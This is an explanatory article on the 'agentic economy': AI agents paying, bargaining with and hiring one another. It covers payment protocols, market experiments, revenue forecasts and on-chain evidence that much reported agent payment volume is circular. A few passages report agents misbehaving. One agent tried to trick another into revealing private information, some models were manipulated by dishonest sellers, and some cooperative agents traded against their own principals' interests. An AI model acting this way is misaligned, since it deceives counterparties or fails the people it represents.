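# The agentic economy: forecasts of AI agents that trade with and hire one another

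## What the agentic economy is and how one agent pays another

The agentic economy is an economy in which AI agents buy, sell, bargain and contract with one another on behalf of people and firms. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as searching for suppliers, haggling over a price and paying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents already do some shopping and buy small amounts of data, and payment companies spent 2025 and 2026 building systems for these purchases. Many economists and payment companies expect agents to make markets cheaper and wider. Some analysts reply that most of the trade counted so far does not reflect real demand. Some AI safety researchers worry that people would lose control of economic life.

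### What the terms cover

Writers use the term "agentic economy" loosely. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a paper by ten Microsoft researchers, gives a usefully narrow definition. In the economy it describes, every consumer has an assistant agent, which passes on the consumer's preferences and personal details, and every business has service agents, which deal with customers and other firms. The economy becomes agentic, by this definition, when the two kinds of agent deal with each other directly. Most products of early 2025 did not work this way. Amazon's Rufus answered shoppers' questions inside Amazon and had no interface for outside agents, while the general-purpose agents of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly dealt with businesses by clicking through ordinary websites as a person would.

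A later paper with the same title, *The Agentic Economy* (2026), uses the term more broadly to include people, robots, protocols, computing and energy supply. "Agent economy" is often a synonym, but *The Agent Economy* (2026) uses it to mean an economy of agents that have no principal. These agents own assets, hold their own digital wallets and make binding agreements, under identities independent of any human operator. "Machine economy" is the oldest of the current names and refers to connected devices, such as cars and solar panels, that pay each other for electricity or data.

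Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much those markets and the human economy can affect each other. If a sandbox were fully permeable and nobody had designed it, its agents would just be taking part in the existing economy. The researchers think present trends lead roughly to this outcome.

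Writers use all these names for activities that have quite different requirements. The simplest is an agent shopping for a person, which the industry calls agentic commerce. It needs only one agent, since the seller can be an ordinary website. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a granola bar gives an agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The agent pays for the advertising space and acquires images, music and a script.

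Bargaining between two agents is more demanding because each represents a different principal. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. One assistant gives up the booking, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The first assistant can spend that currency later on a request that matters more to its own user. Two strangers competing for a hotel room would rarely arrange such a payment.

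An agent can also hire another agent for part of a task. In one example, robot A asks robot B, which is closer, to do a job and pays for its time and energy. Before accepting, B pays a third agent, C, for information on whether the price is fair. A's principal chose neither B nor C and might never learn of them, so we can learn little about how often agents hire each other by counting purchases by shopping agents.

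### From programs to washing machines to agents

Almost forty years ago, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs should charge one another for their services. They called this the agoric approach, after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. The owners of processor time and storage would charge the programs that used them. Those programs would pass the cost on to the programs they served, perhaps plus a royalty, and the final user would pay the total. Miller and Drexler applied Friedrich Hayek's argument for markets to computers. They argued that prices would allocate scarce memory better than one central rule, because knowledge of which task deserves it is scattered among thousands of programmers.

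Simple programs cannot bargain, so Miller and Drexler gave them "business agents" to select subcontractors, set prices and negotiate contracts. For example, a program that needed a lookup table would ask a specialist agent, which would pick a version to suit the current prices of memory and processing. They also saw that the scheme might fail because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps it. For small enough trades, they wrote, even the simplest accounting would cost too much. They expected small programs to form "firms" to reduce these costs, as people do.

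In the 2010s the idea returned, this time applied to household appliances. CoinDesk's *IBM Reveals Proof of Concept for Blockchain-Powered Internet of Things* (2015) reported on a washing machine that IBM and Samsung had set up to order its own detergent and pay the retailer. The same machine ordered spare parts and negotiated its power use with a television, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Empowering the edge*, which called the prospect an "Economy of Things". David Sønstebø, founder of the cryptocurrency IOTA, used that name and "Machine Economy" interchangeably. In IBTimes' *Blockchain design is evolving to power the new 'economy of things'*, he imagined a solar panel selling electricity to a small computing station, which sells analysis to the owners of sensors.

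Fees were again the obstacle. In CoinDesk's *Will the Internet of Things Need Its Own Blockchain?* (2017), Sønstebø said, "Imagine having to pay an 80-cent fee on each data packet." A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and users of the large public ones had to pay for every entry. *On M2M Micropayments* (Strugar, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) presents a way for electric cars to avoid a fee on each payment. The car and the charging station each put down an equal deposit, the car pays continuously as it charges, and only the opening and closing entries go on the main ledger. The prototype was a hobbyist computer that billed for readings from a temperature sensor, with no car or charging station involved. It showed that the payments worked, but not whether machines had much to buy.

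A washing machine can place only the orders its makers foresaw, whereas an agent built on a language model can explain an unusual request to a business it has never dealt with. Rothschild and colleagues call this unscripted interaction. They distinguish it from unrestricted interaction, which depends on whether the companies that control the agents let them talk to outsiders. Their paper, which appeared in May 2025, and the DeepMind paper, which appeared that September, gave the subject its current vocabulary.

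### What each protocol does

Agents from different companies need a shared set of rules, called a protocol, to exchange messages or payments. Five protocols come up often, and they mostly serve different purposes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how an agent uses a tool such as a database or a calendar. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents contact one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it offers, and other agents can then find that agent, send it messages and follow the progress of a task. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither protocol helps an agent decide whether to trust the other party.

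Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent show that it is authorised to buy something. Online card payments assume that a human clicks "buy", but a merchant dealing with an agent can't rely on that click. Under AP2, the agent obtains signed digital documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate gives the merchant cryptographic proof that the agent may make the purchase, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Mandates can be open or closed. Someone who wants concert tickets might sign an open mandate ("two seats, under $200") and leave the agent to buy them later. A closed mandate then covers the exact order. Google added support for these "Human Not Present" payments in version 0.2.

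OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), released in September 2025, lets people check out inside a chat. The buyer picks a product in ChatGPT and confirms the order, which goes to the merchant's own system. The merchant then accepts it, takes the payment and ships the goods. The payment credential works only for that merchant and up to a set amount. ACP is better suited to a person buying a lamp than to an agent that needs one row of data from an unfamiliar seller and another row from a different seller a second later.

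x402 is for that case. It is an open protocol with which software pays for a web resource at the moment it requests it. The name comes from a status code in HTTP, the language of web requests. Everyone has met code 404, "Not Found". Code 402, "Payment Required", had sat in the standard since 1997 with the note that it was reserved for future use, until Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released x402 in May 2025, as HackerNoon's *AI Agents Can Now Pay Autonomously Thanks to x402 and HTTP 402* (2025) recounts.

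### A purchase for 2 cents

Suppose a research agent is writing a report on the coffee trade for its principal and needs last week's export figures. A data agent sells them for 2 cents. The principal has given the research agent a wallet with a few dollars in stablecoins, digital tokens on a blockchain whose price is pegged to a currency, usually the US dollar. The purchase then follows the sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 works*:

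1. The research agent sends an ordinary web request for the figures.
2. The data agent's server replies "402 Payment Required". The reply states the price, the address to pay and the tokens and networks the seller accepts.
3. The research agent signs an authorisation for 2 cents to that address and repeats the request with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
4. The server forwards the signature to a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator checks it and reports that it is valid.
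5. The data agent prepares the figures, and the server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, which records it. One such completed payment is a settlement.
6. The server sends the figures, with confirmation of the payment.

According to Polygon's *How it works*, all this takes two round trips between buyer and seller, with no sign-up or contract. The facilitator relays the payment and, according to Cloudflare, never holds the money. The signature fixes the amount, the recipient and a time window, so a dishonest facilitator could refuse to pass the payment on but could not redirect or increase it. Spark's *x402*, which comes from a payments vendor, emphasizes this protection.

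Coinbase's facilitator gives sellers 1,000 free settlements a month and charges a tenth of a cent for each one after that, according to its price list, *CDP Facilitator*. That fee is 5 percent of a 2-cent sale. Stripe's long-standing list price for an online card payment in the United States is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, so the same sale by card would cost the seller a little over 30 cents in fees, fifteen times what the data agent charges. Because 30 cents of the card fee is fixed, the fee drops to 5 percent only when the purchase reaches about $14.

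Even a fee of a tenth of a cent is too much for an item that costs a hundredth of a cent. The solution resembles the one for the electric cars. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, has the buyer make one deposit in advance and then sign a separate authorisation for each purchase. The seller delivers as soon as it has checked the signature, and Circle later settles many authorisations together. Coinbase offers a similar scheme in which one blockchain entry can cover thousands of payments. Its facilitator had handled more than 100 million transactions on two blockchains, worth $28 million in total, or an average of under 30 cents each. A card network could do much the same without stablecoins if it were willing to add up small debts before charging them.

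The research agent ends up with a set of figures and proof that it paid for them, but nothing in the exchange establishes that the figures are right. Miller and Drexler also foresaw this gap, and proposed reputations for programs, with a cash bond for newcomers that had none. The closest system in use is ERC-8004, a set of public registries on blockchains where agents can register an identity and clients can rate them. Xiong and colleagues examined it on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found the ratings close to worthless. Fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved as if the same few parties controlled them.

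### Who is building it

In April 2026 Coinbase handed control of the x402 protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. The protocol now comes under a new x402 Foundation, which Coinbase first developed with Cloudflare and Stripe. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), the x402 Foundation began full operation on 14 July with 40 members, including Google, Amazon Web Services, Visa, Mastercard and American Express. By then the protocol was meant to carry card payments as well as stablecoins.

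Membership commits these companies to little, and most of them also back other protocols. At the end of April, Google gave AP2 to a different body, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, saw the gift partly as a way for Google to stay involved in the field. Stripe has ACP with OpenAI. Visa's Rubail Birwadker predicted at the July launch that commerce would not run on a single protocol or payment method. According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026), x402 had at least one rival for payments between machines.

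Mastercard has gone further than other card companies towards letting agents pay one another. On 10 June 2026 it launched Agent Pay for Machines with more than 30 partners. The service handles very small, very frequent payments by card, stablecoin or other means. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) repeats the company's example of a merchant's agent that sets up an online shop by buying the domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. Roberts reported in October that Mastercard built the tool on x402.

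Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, also told Roberts that a year earlier the industry had expected MCP and ACP to be the pillars of agentic commerce, and that this already looked outdated. Lambert attributed the growth to personal agents for the mass market, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which require no technical skill to use. Although Lambert has a product to sell, the admission is a reason to treat the current list of protocols as provisional.

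## The case that agents would make markets work better, and the experiments that test it

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when a manufacturer could hire each worker for each task at the going price. He answered that using a market has its own costs, called transaction costs. Where these exceed the cost of a manager giving orders, the work moves inside a firm.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), argue that AI agents could do the searching, bargaining and checking at very low cost. An agent looking for a house to rent in the summer of 2027 could start bargaining with many owners at once in January 2026 and continue for months. People might even let an agent make decisions slightly worse than their own if it saves them enough effort.

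Some of the gain would come from firms that now profit from their customers' mistakes. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage, and an agent that picks the right one would take that profit away. Agents might also make better market designs practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. The method requires people to rank all their options, which hardly anyone would do for thousands of jobs, but an agent could build the ranking from a conversation.

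Shahidi and colleagues also expect problems. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person, a problem economists call congestion. Sellers facing agents that compare everything have a reason to make their prices harder to compare. Easy internet search largely failed to push sellers towards a single price, although many economists had predicted it would. An agent that reveals its principal's tastes also helps a seller work out how much that person would pay.

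The agent must also know what its principal wants. This is fairly easy when the principal is selling a house and cares about price and speed, but much harder when the principal is buying one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of possible partners on people's behalf. When enough traits matter, small errors in the stand-ins leave people worse off than if they had met just two candidates themselves.

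### One firm or many

By Coase's reasoning, cheaper contracting should make firms smaller. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI packages for fields such as law and accounting. Customers buy these packages because connecting the parts themselves is too much work. If an agent can connect them, customers will pay only for the parts that remain hard to assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts that firms will shrink, but unevenly, partly because replacing the systems that hold a company's records is expensive.

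However, agents also make it cheaper to run a large firm. Hadfield and Koh ask why one big firm does not carry out all production, and find that the obstacles are mostly human. People pass on what they know slowly, and most of them dislike work, so managers have to watch them. Agents exchange information almost instantly, their designers can try to remove any tendency to shirk, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, as the cost of keeping different skills in one firm falls, the economy eventually shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones.

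Theory alone doesn't show which effect will be larger. That depends on whether agents cut the cost of dealing with strangers faster than they cut the cost of management. The cost of establishing trust is the hardest to reduce. A firm that runs both the buying and the selling agent has little reason to fear that one will cheat the other, but separate firms need some way to judge each other, and the public agent ratings that exist so far cost only cents to fake. Large firms have an advantage until separate firms have a more reliable way to judge each other.

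### Walled gardens and the web of agents

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild and colleagues focus more on which agents will be allowed to talk to each other. Language models let agents communicate without a script, but the companies that supply the agents decide whether to restrict that communication. A company such as Apple or Google might give assistants away and let them deal only with businesses inside its own system, as app stores do now. Rothschild and colleagues call this a "walled garden". Meta moved towards this in March 2025, when it launched free service agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram that only users of its platforms could reach. The alternative is an open "web of agents", in which people and businesses control their own agents and any agent can deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website.

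Platforms like Expedia have the most to lose from an open web. They earn fees partly by giving buyers and sellers a standard way to deal with each other, which would matter less if a traveller's assistant could deal directly with a hotel's agent. But Rothschild and colleagues point out that intermediaries also provide other services, and travellers may still want trusted suggestions, trip insurance and someone to settle disputes. Platforms could keep selling these, though probably at lower profit because customers could switch easily. A walled garden could keep out fraudulent sellers and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but its owner would gain a great deal of market power.

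A platform's own agent may not act in the customer's interest either, since it may steer people towards whatever the platform prefers to sell. Shahidi and colleagues compare such agents to rented bowling shoes, because they work well on the platform but the customer can't take them elsewhere.

Advertising would change because it mainly buys human attention, and an assistant can consider far more businesses than a person can. Rothschild and colleagues think businesses would very likely pay for a higher rank inside a walled garden, or on an open web with one dominant search service. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) raises the possibility that advertising will move into the agent's decision process, where users might find it harder to spot. On an open web, the scarce resource would be honest human feedback about whether a purchase was any good.

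Rothschild and colleagues expect small payments to become more common in either case. Someone whose assistant often switches between Spotify and Pandora may prefer to pay per use rather than hold two subscriptions. A newspaper could sell an assistant only the parts of a story that the user doesn't already know. The researchers expect this unbundling to go furthest on an open web.

A small experiment supports their view that agents will still need institutions. In a blog post, Imas and Krishnan describe giving each agent one good and the goal of getting another. When 8 to 12 agents bartered, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. The agents could also issue IOUs, but these never came to be used as money. Once Imas and Krishnan added an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate reached 100 percent. The experiment shows that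 being able to talk was not enough for these agents to trade reliably, but it is little guide to real markets because the setting was extremely simple and the exchange worked perfectly.

### Selling a broken bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and real goods. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee had an agent and a $100 budget. The agents spent a week posting listings, haggling and closing deals on Slack, the office messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

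Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People handed over the goods afterwards in only one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

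In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with the weaker agent, Haiku. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Haiku sold one broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus.

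The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice, which matters because customers normally leave a bad agent only if they know it is bad. After seeing the results of all four markets, participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred their results from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

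*The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues that Hadfield and Koh cite, also found "large disparities" in how well different AI agents bargained. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price.

The sample was a small, unusual group of 69 volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents. They were trading spare belongings with colleagues, and only 52 finished the survey. Nobody was trying to exploit the agents, as a business might. The price estimates cover only deals that took place, so they may overstate Opus's effect if it was better at finding good opportunities. More fundamentally, Anthropic ran no market in which the same people traded for themselves, so the agents' results can't be compared with theirs. Forty-six percent, including one person who had just acquired a snowboard identical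 to the one he owned, said they would pay for such an agent, which suggests that they found it useful.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) then ran a more controlled market, in which employees from six offices gave away books. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their principals' on 61 percent of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a chat, though a coin toss would get 50 percent. The market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their principals, the difficulty Liang's model describes. When Anthropic reran the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

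Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one, which helped the group but left their principals worse off. The same report describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents. In one, an agent tried to trick the other into revealing private information.

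### When more choice makes agents worse

Shahidi and colleagues expect much of the benefit to come from agents' ability to search far more widely than people. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market built largely at Microsoft. Assistant agents represented customers, who might want a plate of flautas and outdoor seating, for example. Service agents represented Mexican restaurants or, in a separate version, building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid.

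The customer's score for each purchase was *V* × *F* − *P*, where *P* is the price and *F* is 1 if the order included everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. *V* is the value of a correct order, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the average price of a meal was $10, a customer who paid that price gained $10 if the order was correct and lost $10 if it was not.

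When the system gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. The assistants learned about the amenities by asking, which the optimists expect agents to do well.

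However, the assistants did worse with longer lists of search results. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning in this test) and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving its food. The models differed more in how easily dishonest sellers could manipulate them. Some resisted almost every attempt, while others gave those sellers most of their business.

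These customers and restaurants were invented, and the agents did not learn from one purchase to the next. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their market design contributed to the poor choices. A market that held back offers until several had arrived might avoid much of the problem.

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but the closest study to a repeat covers only part of what they measured. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models, including the newer GPT-5.4, make 3,600 hotel choices drawn from 179 real properties in New York. Five weak models nearly always booked the first hotel on the list, while the more capable ones did not. However, the best models in Magentic Marketplace already ignored list order and still accepted the first offer they received. *PriceBench* did not test early offers, so it remains unclear whether newer models would also accept the first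 one.

Kireyev's main finding is that different models make different choices on identical tasks. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393. GPT-5.4's choices implied that one extra point of review score was worth $107 a night, compared with $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller version. Someone who switched to the smaller model to save money could end up spending more on hotels.

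### Agents that hire agents

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance platform whose workers are all AI agents. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains. Its skill is hidden, but its reputation is public. The platform ranks bids by a fixed formula, reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ bid)^0.4, with some random noise, so a low bid can make up for a middling reputation. In the main experiments the program drew the quality of each job from the agent's hidden skill, and the agents did no actual work.

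Eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs on offer in each.

| Competitor | Share of the market (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6 |
| Fixed strategy: specialise | 7.1 |
| Fixed strategy: chase the biggest budgets | 5.2 |
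| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B led mainly by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the client's budget. The platform's rules also had large effects. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, winning bids late in the simulation fell from 71 to 61 percent of the budget. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee roughly doubled the clients' benefit, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale.

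Software can work on several jobs at once, so a few agents can take most of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. In a market of 100 agents that acted at random, it was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared agents with people in the same laboratory market, where sellers know more than buyers. More of the agents than the people took part, but the agents' trade went to far fewer sellers. Both results fit Hadfield and Koh's suggestion that agents could favour a few large suppliers.

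Chiu and colleagues used a formula to do the hiring, so they could not show how agents behave as employers. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) let agents both hire and do the work. They used 25 agents with different specialities, running mostly on small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent had to hire another to do its tasks, which included real data analysis and document editing. The hiring agent chose among sealed bids, inspected the finished work and paid between half and all of the agreed price.

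When agents hired one another, the surplus on each completed task (the value of the work minus the cost of computing) was 1.58 times what it was when they did their own tasks. But the agents judged mediocre work poorly, and they underpaid for 14 percent of the work that was good enough. Bidding, choosing and checking used too much computing for single-task contracts to be worthwhile, so Liu and colleagues had to bundle ten tasks into each contract. Miller and Drexler had worried about this kind of overhead, but here it also included the cost of thinking about the deal.

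The experiment does not answer Coase's question. Agents that did their own work often had to work outside their speciality, so almost any sensible division of labour might have helped. A single firm could also send each task to the right specialist, without bids or arguments over payment, but Liu and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

### What would show that principals gain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines whether agents bargaining in supply chains advance their principals' economic interests. It distinguishes between deals that create value, deals that transfer it to the other side, and deals that destroy it through delay or terms worse than no deal. By that standard, the price gap in Project Deal is a transfer, since every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer. The additional deals may have created value, but Anthropic could not tell how many the employees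 would have made on their own.

A convincing test would have a large group of ordinary buyers and sellers write down what each item was worth to them before trading. Researchers would then randomly assign them to trade in person, through a weak agent or through a strong one, and subtract prices and agents' fees from the value of what they got. The economists' case would be much stronger if both buyers and sellers with agents, even weak ones, gained more than people trading in person, and still did as the number of sellers grew from a handful to hundreds. If people with strong agents gained only what everyone else lost, the agents would have made bargaining easier without making the market work better.

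## How large the trade is forecast to be and how large it is now

Forecasts of agentic commerce run into the trillions of dollars. In the best-known one, *The agentic commerce opportunity*, Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025) of the consultancy McKinsey estimate that by 2030 agents could "orchestrate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer spending worldwide, including $900 billion to $1 trillion in American retail. The total covers goods but not services or purchases by businesses. A footnote attributes these "early estimations" to US Census data and forecast adoption rates, so the result depends on how many shoppers McKinsey assumes will use agents. McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* repeats the global range and says agents could reach it "even under moderate scenarios".

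Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, made a larger forecast for an earlier date. It predicts that by 2028 AI agents will be intermediaries in 90 percent of purchases between businesses, pushing more than $15 trillion through "AI agent exchanges". The announcement doesn't explain how Gartner made the forecast and refers its clients to a fuller report.

Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) covers only the United States and predicts $300 billion to $500 billion of agentic commerce by 2030, or roughly 15 to 25 percent of online sales, again without showing a method. Bain includes purchases that agents have "initiated, influenced, or completed", but excludes those where AI only helped with search. At the end of the page, Bain makes the much stronger claim that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions". Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) gives a lower range of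 $190 billion to $385 billion. The highest estimate for the United States is about five times the lowest.

McKinsey, Gartner and Bain all sell advice to companies that want to prepare for the change these three firms predict. Bain's page ends by inviting readers to get in touch. This is a reason to want to see the assumptions behind the forecasts, though the forecasts may still be right.

The forecasts also cover more than trade between agents. If a retailer's assistant influences someone's choice of a $300 coffee machine, Bain can count the full $300, though only one agent took part and the person might have bought the machine anyway. If a manufacturer orders its usual steel through an agent, the full price likewise counts toward Gartner's total. Schumacher and colleagues describe agents bargaining with other agents, but their total also includes agents that use ordinary websites.

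### What card networks see

Card networks are well placed to observe consumer purchases, and in late 2026 they saw few by agents. That October, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors he expected agentic commerce to stay "very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business over the next four quarters (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa had processed 281 billion transactions in a year but did not disclose how many came from agents. It expected business payments, particularly automatic payment of invoices, to be among the first uses to catch on.

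In July, Mastercard cited research that put agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4 percent of transactions and 0.2 percent of value. The share of value would have to grow 75-fold to reach the bottom of Bain's range by 2030, or nearly triple every year for four years. The comparison is rough because Mastercard's figure is global and Bain also counts purchases that agents only influence.

That difference in definition matters because Bain's forecast could come true with few people ever letting an agent buy anything, depending on how much help counts as influence. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 48 percent of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase, but Visa found that consumers "guard their wallets" when it comes to paying. Merchants can't easily measure AI's influence from their own records, because only 23 percent of them can tell AI traffic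 from human traffic.

The networks are still preparing for growth. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use in October and expected to double that number within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with digital stand-ins for people's existing cards, which would preserve the cards' rewards and spending controls, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

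### The evidence for rapid growth

Payments through x402, the protocol that lets software pay for a web resource when requesting it, are easier to count because they appear on public blockchains. The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million of them on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

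*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports two further findings that suggest people are using agents regularly. The median wait between funding a new wallet and first spending from it fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71 percent a year earlier. A developer who was only curious would be less likely to keep adding money. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, expects exponential growth as more sellers accept these payments and attract more buyers.

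Small payments account for little of the money, though. In an earlier Chainalysis count, payments above $1 made up 95 percent of the value, Roy reports in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

### Sorting 136.7 million payments

A payment count shows demand only if the buyer and seller are different parties. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, checked this for 280 days of payments on Base, from September 2025 to June 2026. They worked in four steps:

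1. They picked out the x402 payments. Each had to use the kind of signed authorisation that x402 uses on Base, and one of 30 known facilitators had to have submitted it to the blockchain. This gave 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million.
2. They found the real payer. The blockchain shows the facilitator as the sender, so they took the payer from the signature instead.
3. They grouped related wallets into clusters, mainly by tracing wallets to the same source of money. They did not use exchanges to link wallets, because an exchange sends money to many unrelated customers.
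4. They looked at both ends of every payment. A payment was fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if it stayed in a cluster that no money ever left. It was internal if both wallets belonged to one cluster but some money did leave that cluster. They called everything else unattributed.

| Category | Share of settlements (%) | Share of value (%) | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20 | 54.08 | 82 cents |
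| Internal to a linked cluster | 63.78 | 16.82 | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 15.02 | 29.09 | 63 cents |

Three wallets produced nearly all the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster belonged to an operator called lnpay. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address. Of the $415,765 that arrived there, 98.34 percent went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues did not call lnpay's payments fictitious, because a little of the money went elsewhere.

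They put demand from independent parties somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure counts everything they could not prove fictitious, including all the internal payments, because a company that holds wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern while serving real demand. The lower figure counts only the unattributed money that reached a seller listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true amount could be much higher than this, since the figure omits any genuine seller outside the catalogue. It could also be lower, since the method may have missed connections between buyers and listed sellers.

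Inflating the count costs very little. The average settlement was worth about 32 cents ($44.1 million divided by 136.7 million settlements). Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all of them for about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, is $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent each. Facilitators pay these fees, so someone who sends money in a circle gets nearly all of it back and may also climb public rankings of services by number of payments. The largest facilitator began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026, and volume then had its biggest sustained fall. Some of the big clusters also shut down that month, so the fee may not be the only cause.

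The number of payments grew between October 2025 and January 2026 even though the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 14,581, because the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832.

These results make Chainalysis's evidence harder to interpret. One would expect an 18-minute wait from a developer who gives an agent money for a task, but also from a script that creates wallets and spends from them immediately. Ling and colleagues list wallets that start up together among the established signs of faked activity. Repeat deposits are also ambiguous, because money that returns to its source can go out again. But the largest clusters had gone quiet before the third quarter of 2026, so they can't explain why the wait was so short by then.

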